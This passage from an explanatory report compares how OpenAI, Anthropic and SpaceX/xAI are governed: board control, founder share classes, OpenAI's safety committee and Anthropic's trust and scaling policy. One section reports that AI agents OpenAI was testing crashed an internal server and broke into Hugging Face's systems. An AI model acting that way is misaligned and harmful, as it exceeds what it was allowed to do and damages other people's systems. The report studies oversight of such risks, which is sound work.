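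According to the prospectus, SpaceX's executives are directly responsible for managing risk, and the board oversees them. Two committees are planned for the listing, one for auditing and one for pay and nominations. The board may create others, but the prospectus does not describe any safety body whose consent Musk would need before xAI released a model.

### The case for and against

One argument for the ordinary company is that everyone knows who is responsible. Stockholders can blame the board for a bad decision and, if no founder controls the votes, eventually replace it. The company can also decide quickly, which matters if a released model turns out to be dangerous and has to be withdrawn the same day.

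Defenders of founder control add that it lets a company plan further ahead, as Fortune noted of dual-class shares. A founder who cannot be outvoted can hold back a lucrative model without fearing that investors will overrule the decision. Anthropic's founders, who hold a majority of the general stockholder votes through a single special share, make a similar argument. The advantage is real, but it depends on the founder's judgment, because the same votes would protect a founder who released the model too early.

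Critics object first that a founder can hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in May, fund overseers complained that Musk would have 79% of SpaceX's votes with 42% of its equity (the 79% is an earlier estimate; the prospectus gives 82.4%). Outside investors would bear most of the losses from his mistakes, and "as a mathematical matter" he could lose his job only if he voted for his own removal.

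One vote per share would address that complaint, but stockholders would still have a financial reason to care about harm to other people only if it was likely to cost the company money. People whom a model might injure have no vote unless they own shares. Directors of an ordinary company, unlike those of a public benefit corporation, also have no express duty to balance those people's interests against the stockholders'.

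When shareholders raise safety concerns, a controlling founder can outvote them. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It is hard to know whether a company without a controlling founder would have listened sooner, but its shareholders could have replaced the directors.

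Whoever holds most of the votes in an ordinary company can therefore eventually decide who sits on its board, and the corporate form does not require anyone independent of management to examine a model before release. If Musk wanted xAI to release a model against the advice of its safety staff, SpaceX's directors could vote to stop him, but he could replace five of the eight by signing a written consent.

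## What does nonprofit control of OpenAI guarantee?

At OpenAI, unlike at SpaceX, a body outside management can stop a model's release. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that chooses the directors of the business, has a Safety and Security Committee with this power. Since October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have backed the committee's power to refuse a release and the Foundation's power to choose directors, which keeps investors from electing the board. The agreements do much less to ensure that the committee hears about a danger in time, or that the Foundation's directors are different people from the business directors they supervise.

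### A board without owners

OpenAI set up its nonprofit in 2015 as a "non-stock corporation", so its directors have no stockholders to answer to and instead serve a stated purpose. *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes that purpose from the founding document: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

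The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are everyone alive. Unlike stockholders, they cannot vote directors out or sue them, so the state acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in that state.

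A charity's directors also commonly choose their own successors, as OpenAI's did under the 2016 bylaws. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, the law professor Jill Horwitz asked whether the new board would be "self-perpetuating", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The terms OpenAI later agreed with California give nobody outside the Foundation a say in who joins its board. This prevents investors from choosing directors, but it also means a board that neglects its purpose can keep recruiting people who agree with it.

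### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and a grants programme. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and Delaware's review took more than a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and Delaware issued a statement of no objection.

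The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. Michael Dorff, a business law specialist at UCLA, explained to Engadget why a special class is safer than a large stake. A nonprofit with most of the ordinary shares would be in charge "at least for a while", but the company could later dilute its stake by issuing more shares. A class of stock with its own right to elect directors keeps that right however many other shares the company issues.

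At closing, the Foundation held only 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar.

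As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the company or its main assets, or to issue more Class N shares.

Investors kept one power over OpenAI Group's board, which is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), stockholders can do this by a two-thirds vote, but can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation could not block a removal with its 26% alone, but the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation would name the replacements.

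Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop the change. The Foundation's directors could therefore end nonprofit control without anyone else's consent.

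Class N also provides a way around the rule that two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive. There were eight such directors by autumn 2026, so dismissal took six votes. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, according to Shopifreaks' report of an analysis by Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer.

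Suppose only five of OpenAI Group's directors want to dismiss Altman. They might win over the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, which had eleven members. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, those seven could remove the three dissenters from the Group's board, and the original five could then dismiss Altman. The two-thirds rule would slow them down, and the delay could give opponents time to organise, as staff and Microsoft did within a few days in 2023.

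### What "only the mission" excludes

In September 2025 OpenAI promised that its mission would guide safety decisions. The final terms are stricter and require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On other issues, they balance several interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily do.

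A director of an ordinary company who holds back a profitable model must have a reason why this benefits the company, but at OpenAI Group a risk to the public is reason enough. A director who votes to release a model that may be unsafe because the company needs revenue breaks the charter, although that motive would be hard to prove.

The rule does not specify how cautious to be. A director could honestly believe that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner, or from OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals. The mission's core wording does not mention safety either. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in Mint by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped "safely" from its mission statement. This probably changed no legal duty, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation,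 not the one in the tax filing. Delaware's announcement nonetheless treats safe development as part of the mission.

A larger gap is that OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that can find software vulnerabilities presumably does, but it is less clear whether a contract to supply the Pentagon or lobbying against an AI safety law would. If the directors treat such a decision as purely commercial, they can weigh stockholders' interests again.

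### Who decides on a release

Management decides first, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The Safety and Security Committee then makes the final decision, according to TechCrunch reporting that Cadena 3 relayed in Spanish in *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

It is less clear whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. Under one clause of the California memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. Another clause lets it require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee only has the power to halt, OpenAI can release a model without waiting for its approval, and the committee will not object if nobody has briefed it. OpenAI has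 published neither the contract that sets out the approval right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

Under either reading, the committee can block a release but cannot order one. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority after giving California advance notice. The memorandum bars the committee's chair, but not its other members, from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

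The Preparedness Framework guarantees less, because OpenAI wrote it and can rewrite it. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticised OpenAI in September for not updating the framework since April 2025, which meant the text mentioned neither the new corporate structure nor the committee's agreed power to halt a release. The framework requires OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaching the second policy, but that policy does not include the requirement to stop development.

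In early September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a model called Astra. It had classed Astra's cyberattack abilities as critical before writing the safeguards that the framework promised for that level. In August, the company had said it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for this but objected that it was improvising rules it should have had ready.

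### How the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, gave the best public evidence when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and had many other times delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He did not recall any pushback.

So the committee has acted, and management has complied at least twice. Because Kolter used the word "requested", it is unclear what would have happened if management had refused. Not For Private Gain noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers, which makes it hard to tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that management badly wanted.

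The committee may also lack resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had hired people to make grants. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply the staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, it is probably because the Foundation has not insisted on them.

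### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff had noticed irregular activity among the agents as early as May but had not understood what it meant. OpenAI then made several decisions about whether to continue. *Not For Private Gain* and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* make it possible to date those decisions.

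| Date in 2026 | Decision | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Continue | Responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 7 July | Resume | OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations three days after agents had crashed an internal server |
| 18 August | Slow down | OpenAI announced new safeguards and steps to slow training |
| 28 August | Resume | OpenAI restarted its largest training run |
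| September | Stop | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The break-in came on the weekend after the decision of 7 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the June and July decisions before the break-in. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. According to Cadena 3, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the second week of September. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not say whether management or the committee ordered it.

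A veto over releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models concerned. The committee's wider authority to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment" could have covered the evaluation, but its members could have acted only if somebody had told them about it. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receive the same safety information as that board, but this informs him only if staff tell the board. An employee decided on 27 June that an evaluation could continue, and that employee would have had to recognise the problem as serious before anyone on either board could use their powers.

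No board should rule on every suspicious log file, but a rule requiring the committee's consent to restart the tests after agents had crashed a server would have been workable. It might still have failed if the committee had accepted the engineers' assurance that they had fixed the problem.

### Nine directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counted eleven directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If the Foundation's board voted on replacing OpenAI Group's whole board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own removal.

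Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* made the harsher point in 2025 that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. The *Report Card* also identifies financial conflicts of interest. It says that Altman and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat throughout the 2023 crisis, held personal stakes in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

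The terms require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are outside management and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain observed that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

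OpenAI says that it shares directors between the two boards to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a reasonable argument, because the outside directors of 2023 knew too little about the company they supervised, and a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might know even less. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but training does not provide an independent second opinion when the same people vote on both boards.

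The agreements required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models from people's feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

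This satisfies Delaware's requirement for two such directors. The wording in California's memorandum, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", could mean that someone already on both boards in 2025 had to leave OpenAI Group's board. When a new person was added, everyone already on both boards stayed on both.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment gave the committee expertise and a member who has no vote on the business, but he cannot overrule the nine directors who vote on both boards.

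### Who can enforce the mission

The public's main source of evidence is supposed to be a report on progress towards the mission, which OpenAI Group must publish at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the first report had still not been published in September 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that it explain when the committee had delayed models, what staff had told the committee about incidents, and how directors handled their two loyalties. The agreement requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a much vaguer report.

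The attorneys general are responsible for enforcement and can act if the Foundation's directors fail in their duty to the mission, for instance by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. California can also take a breach of the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Its attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the *Report Card*. But the memorandum binds only its two parties, and they can end it by mutual written consent. A future attorney general who cared less could release OpenAI from its promises in the memorandum without asking a court or the public.

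Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the mission himself through a lawsuit, which *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) describes as a challenge to the for-profit restructuring. The trial did not undo the new structure, and months later the Foundation still appointed OpenAI Group's directors and OpenAI was still preparing for a stock market listing. The case did bring out testimony that nobody would otherwise have heard, including Kolter's. But this safeguard depended on a plaintiff who had enormous resources and owned a competitor.

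A dispute over the chocolate maker Hershey suggests that a determined attorney general can help stop a charity from selling a company it controls. In 2002 the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School held about 77% of the company's votes, and its trustees began looking for a buyer so they could diversify the school's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey, and in September a court temporarily barred it. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley.

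The attorney general acted within weeks, in time to stop an irreversible sale. But he was defending a town's economy, while the trust existed to educate poor children. Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) argues that blocking the sale cost the trust hundreds of millions of dollars. An attorney general might likewise protect OpenAI's jobs in California more eagerly than its mission, and the memorandum lists the headquarters' location among the matters that require 21 days' notice. An attorney general would also have less time to stop a model release, which can happen in an afternoon, than a sale, which has to wait for paperwork.

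In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used a different power, its voting control, to replace directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. It controlled about 77% of the votes through its holding company. In October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on how quickly to change the board. Shareholders elected replacements in November, led by the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen.

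OpenAI's Foundation could act even faster because it needs no stockholder vote. But Novo Nordisk's directors and its foundation could disagree because they were largely different people. Their dispute was also about the company's commercial direction, so it is weak evidence that a foundation will replace directors to protect the public.

### What a listing would change

According to Dina, OpenAI was considering going public as early as 2027. Bracy says its nonprofit would be the first American charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. New investors' shares would carry no vote for directors. Nothing in the October terms makes Class N expire if OpenAI goes public, but Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the committee's contractual rights would both survive.

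A listing might even weaken investors' power to remove directors at first, because nearly all the votes outside the Foundation are easier to win when a few large holders own them than when millions of people do. It would also require OpenAI to publish more about its structure and risks. Bracy and her coalition of more than 50 organisations have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to insist on this disclosure before any sale of shares.

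The share price would put pressure on the directors. If the committee halted a major release, they could see within minutes how much investors had lost, and the Foundation's own wealth would fall too. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's judgment.

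A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to reduce that conflict by selling shares while keeping its Class N shares. Its directors would still control OpenAI, but the charity would have less to gain from a hasty release. The directors may not want to give up a share of OpenAI's growth, and under the October terms they alone would decide whether to sell.

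## What do public benefit status and Anthropic's trust guarantee?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects enough directors to have the chief executive dismissed, but it cannot itself stop a model's release. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not oblige them to.

### What the statute requires

Section 362 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation's charter to name at least one public benefit. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that its earliest charter, from 2021, named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead, so a company can reword its purpose.

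Section 365 requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the people the company affects and the stated benefit, but it doesn't set weights for the three. Suppose Anthropic's directors have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months, losing $5 billion in sales. They could choose either, provided they had studied the evidence and considered all three interests. OpenAI Group's directors have less freedom, because on safety questions they may consider only the mission.

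Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid any decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not in itself a conflict. Directors without a conflict who get the balance wrong do not normally have to pay damages. People a model might harm have no claim of their own, because the stated benefit does not create a duty to them.

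Under Section 367, only stockholders can sue over how the board balances interests. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made this threshold far easier to meet. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2% stake would have cost around $22 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares.

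A safety campaign with one wealthy donor could afford that, though it would generally need to own the shares before the decision it wanted to challenge. An investor who found Anthropic too cautious could sue under the same section. In either case, the court would apply the same lenient test of what directors may decide.

A company can also give up public benefit status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, but since 2020 it has applied its ordinary rule for charter amendments. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it unless the charter sets a higher bar. At Anthropic, the ordinary rule would require the support of at least four directors and, while the founders hold their special share, four of the seven founders.

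The public may not hear about such a change. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. In August 2025, CNBC reported that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but in both states the company's board and owners decide whether to drop the status.

### How the trust gained a majority

Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted a trust because public benefit status alone still gives directors reason to please stockholders first. The status permits directors to weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a stockholder with different motives.

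An early version of Anthropic's trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. In 2023 the company turned it into a purpose trust, a legal arrangement that serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and issued it a new class of stock, Class T, which let it elect a growing number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a plan for the trust to elect one director at first, then two, then three out of five.

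The trust made its first appointment late. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a commentary on charters he had obtained from Delaware, the trust was due to elect a director in September 2023, but the choice of Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024. The charter gave the trust a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November. By the time of the listing, the board had seven seats, and the trust elected four of them.

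The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation three years later.

### A share for the founders

Until 2026 no other party had influence comparable to the trust's. The Legal 500 noted that the first draft of Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, contained no special share for the founders. A later draft added one. Without it, the seven co-founders would not have a majority of the votes, because each was to own only about 3.2% of the ordinary voting stock after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

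Anthropic listed with five classes of common stock. NDTV Profit described most of their terms, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing for his newsletter thezvi, explained how Class E votes are divided. Anthropic's Class N stock takes votes away, which is almost the opposite of what OpenAI's Class N share does.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
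| A | Public investors, founders, staff | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
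| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to shares pledged to charity | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC votes the share, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) pointed out that any four founders can therefore direct it. Those four could outvote the other three founders and every public investor combined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has only one vote and cannot direct the share alone.

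The seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question if one abstains or leaves. When they don't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarised the final prospectus. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 over a director, the Class F votes split 60 to 40 too, so the Class A majority wins and the divided founders have surprisingly little power.

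The Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and a further 450 days then pass, the share ends and Anthropic takes it back without payment. Certain other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end it. Until the share ends, a smaller group of founders can keep the full 50.1%. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could direct a majority of the general vote under the normal rule.

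Once the share is gone, the trust still elects its four directors and Class A holders elect the other three. The board then becomes staggered, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, so investors could no longer replace all three of their directors at one annual meeting. Class E disappears along with Class F, which leaves the trust stronger than at the listing.

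### Who can overrule whom

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself. If the trustees wanted him gone, they would have to go through the board:

1. They remove any of their four directors who support him, and elect others.
2. The four directors vote to dismiss him. Four out of seven is a majority, so this is enough unless the company's rules demand more.
3. The founders object, but their votes fill only the other three seats, so they cannot reinstate him by an ordinary vote.

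On paper, Amodei is much easier to remove than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. Zuckerberg can replace a board that dismisses him, and SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk.

Anthropic's chief executive is also easier to remove than he was in 2023. Four directors could now dismiss him, the same number that dismissed Sam Altman at OpenAI that November. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. The trust had not yet announced its first director at the time.

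| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block or reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust, by replacing its four directors |
| Replace one of the trust's four directors | The trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Replace one of the other three | Any four founders | No other stockholders, while Class F exists |
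| Merge with another company | The board and the stockholders | Either four directors or four founders |
| Choose a new trustee | The existing trustees | No ordinary stockholder vote |
| Release a model | Management | The board |

A merger needs two separate majorities, so neither the founders nor the trust's directors can approve one alone. Dismissing the chief executive and releasing a model each need only one body's consent. The board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt releases, but the published accounts of the filing describe no such power for Anthropic's.

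The trust's four-seat majority may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz described one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust could not count on that seat, it would have only three of the seven directors and would need support from a director the founders had elected.

### Overriding the trust

From the beginning, a large enough vote of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and made it harder to use as the trust gained seats. Stein-Perlman found the thresholds in the charter in force in 2024, which gave stockholders two ways to make such a change. Both also required the approval of three quarters of the board.

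| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First route** (all three groups must agree) | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, held by early investors | More than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| **Second route** | | |
| All general votes counted together | 75% | 85% |

The requirement for three quarters of the board to agree protected the trust more than the stockholder percentages did. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three whom the trust could elect. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. Trustees who saw such a vote coming could also have replaced any wavering director.

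The old formula almost certainly had to change with the listing, because preferred stock normally turns into common stock when a company goes public. Mowshowitz concluded from the new terms that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, employees have taken over a role that outside investors used to have, since under the first of the old routes the founders could not act unless two groups of investors agreed.

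How much this weakens the trust depends on the percentage of employee votes required and on whether the board must also consent. If the board must propose the override, as it must propose an ordinary charter change, the trust's four directors could refuse, and the founders and employees could do little about it. If the override works outside the charter, for example through the agreement that governs the trust, it threatens the trust much more.

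Class E also spreads voting power unevenly among employees. Because votes are based on charitable pledges, a few early employees who pledged large holdings could outvote thousands of recent recruits.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no votes, so they had to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic staff who wanted Amodei back after a dismissal brought about by the trust could join the founders in using a legal power against it.

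### The 2026 rewrite of the safety policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published rules for developing dangerous models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy, the original 2023 version required stronger safeguards for more capable models and implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. A longtime critic reported hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

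Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It also replaced much of the old system with published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

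Suppose a new model could help with a serious cyberattack and adequate safeguards are three months away. Anthropic was supposed to wait under its old policy, but the new one allows it to continue if a rival is close behind. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to pause when pausing would be hardest commercially.

Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying it out, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees were therefore entitled to advise on the rewrite, but it did not need their consent.

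The trustees had a stronger power available, because the trust was already entitled to elect a majority of the board. If they thought the rewrite betrayed the company's purpose, they could have appointed directors to reject or reverse it. That would have been a drastic response to a dispute over one policy, and a limited veto would have given them a milder option.

The trustees may well have agreed with the change, since a company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. The trust's purpose is to see that Anthropic balances competing interests responsibly, and this does not commit it to any particular rule. But because the trustees were only consulted, they did not have to vote in public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed or simply chose not to oppose the change.

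Anthropic took the same position in the registration statement it published in late October. As Mowshowitz read it, the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its AI research. The directors can lawfully hold this view, and public benefit status gives stockholders very little chance of overturning it in court.

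### Whether the trustees can do the job

The best argument for the trust is that its members have nothing to gain from a hasty release. If Anthropic delayed a model and its shares fell by a third, the trustees would lose no money. The OpenAI Foundation would lose money if OpenAI's shares fell, because it owns about a quarter of the business it oversees. Public investors cannot vote the trustees out, and a rival cannot gain control of the board by buying shares.

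The founders' voting share makes Anthropic even more stable, since it lets them refuse a merger or outvote investors who want faster growth. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, which reduces their personal gain from a higher share price. But the remaining fifth of each founder's stake was worth more than $4 billion at the first day's closing price. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (2026) reported.

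The trustees have no stake, but the directors they choose can have one. The trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in 2025, and he had share awards worth about $900,000 at that price. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he had set up was also interested in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares. Neither fact shows that he would put profit before safety, but the directors would vote on a release, not the trustees.

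Critics also question how independent the trustees are of the founders, since a board that included founders chose the first five. But the founders have no formal vote on successors, and the original link weakens each time the trustees choose a new member. The trust still has the weakness of any body that picks its own successors, as does the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reported that Anthropic used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. The trust still has the final say on its own four directors, but a committee that screens candidates or briefs the trustees could influence whom they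 choose.

Mowshowitz instead worries that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its recent appointments support this view. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. It later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

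People like these may be well suited to choosing directors and standing up to a chief executive, which is most of what the trust can do. Bernanke has also made emergency decisions with incomplete information. But to know when to replace a director over safety, the trustees must recognise when the company is taking an unacceptable risk. Without enough technical knowledge, they depend on advisers or on the staff whose work they are judging. OpenAI's 2023 board had the same difficulty, even though the company's chief scientist was a member.

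It is also unclear who could act if the trustees neglected their duty. In 2024 Stein-Perlman feared that the company, and stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough, could control the trustees through a provision that let them enforce the trust agreement. The provision may instead have let them sue only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. Either way, people who might be harmed by Anthropic's models would have to rely on the company or its investors to take the trustees to court.

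Even trustees willing to act would have to consider Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers. By the time it listed, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Nearly $70 billion of that fell due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Google and Amazon, which supply much of its computing power, have few votes but could put pressure on the board as Microsoft did at OpenAI. The board could probably afford a pause of a few months, but if a longer one cut deeply into sales, the directors would soon have to renegotiate with the suppliers or raise new money.

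## How would decentralised voting govern an AI developer?

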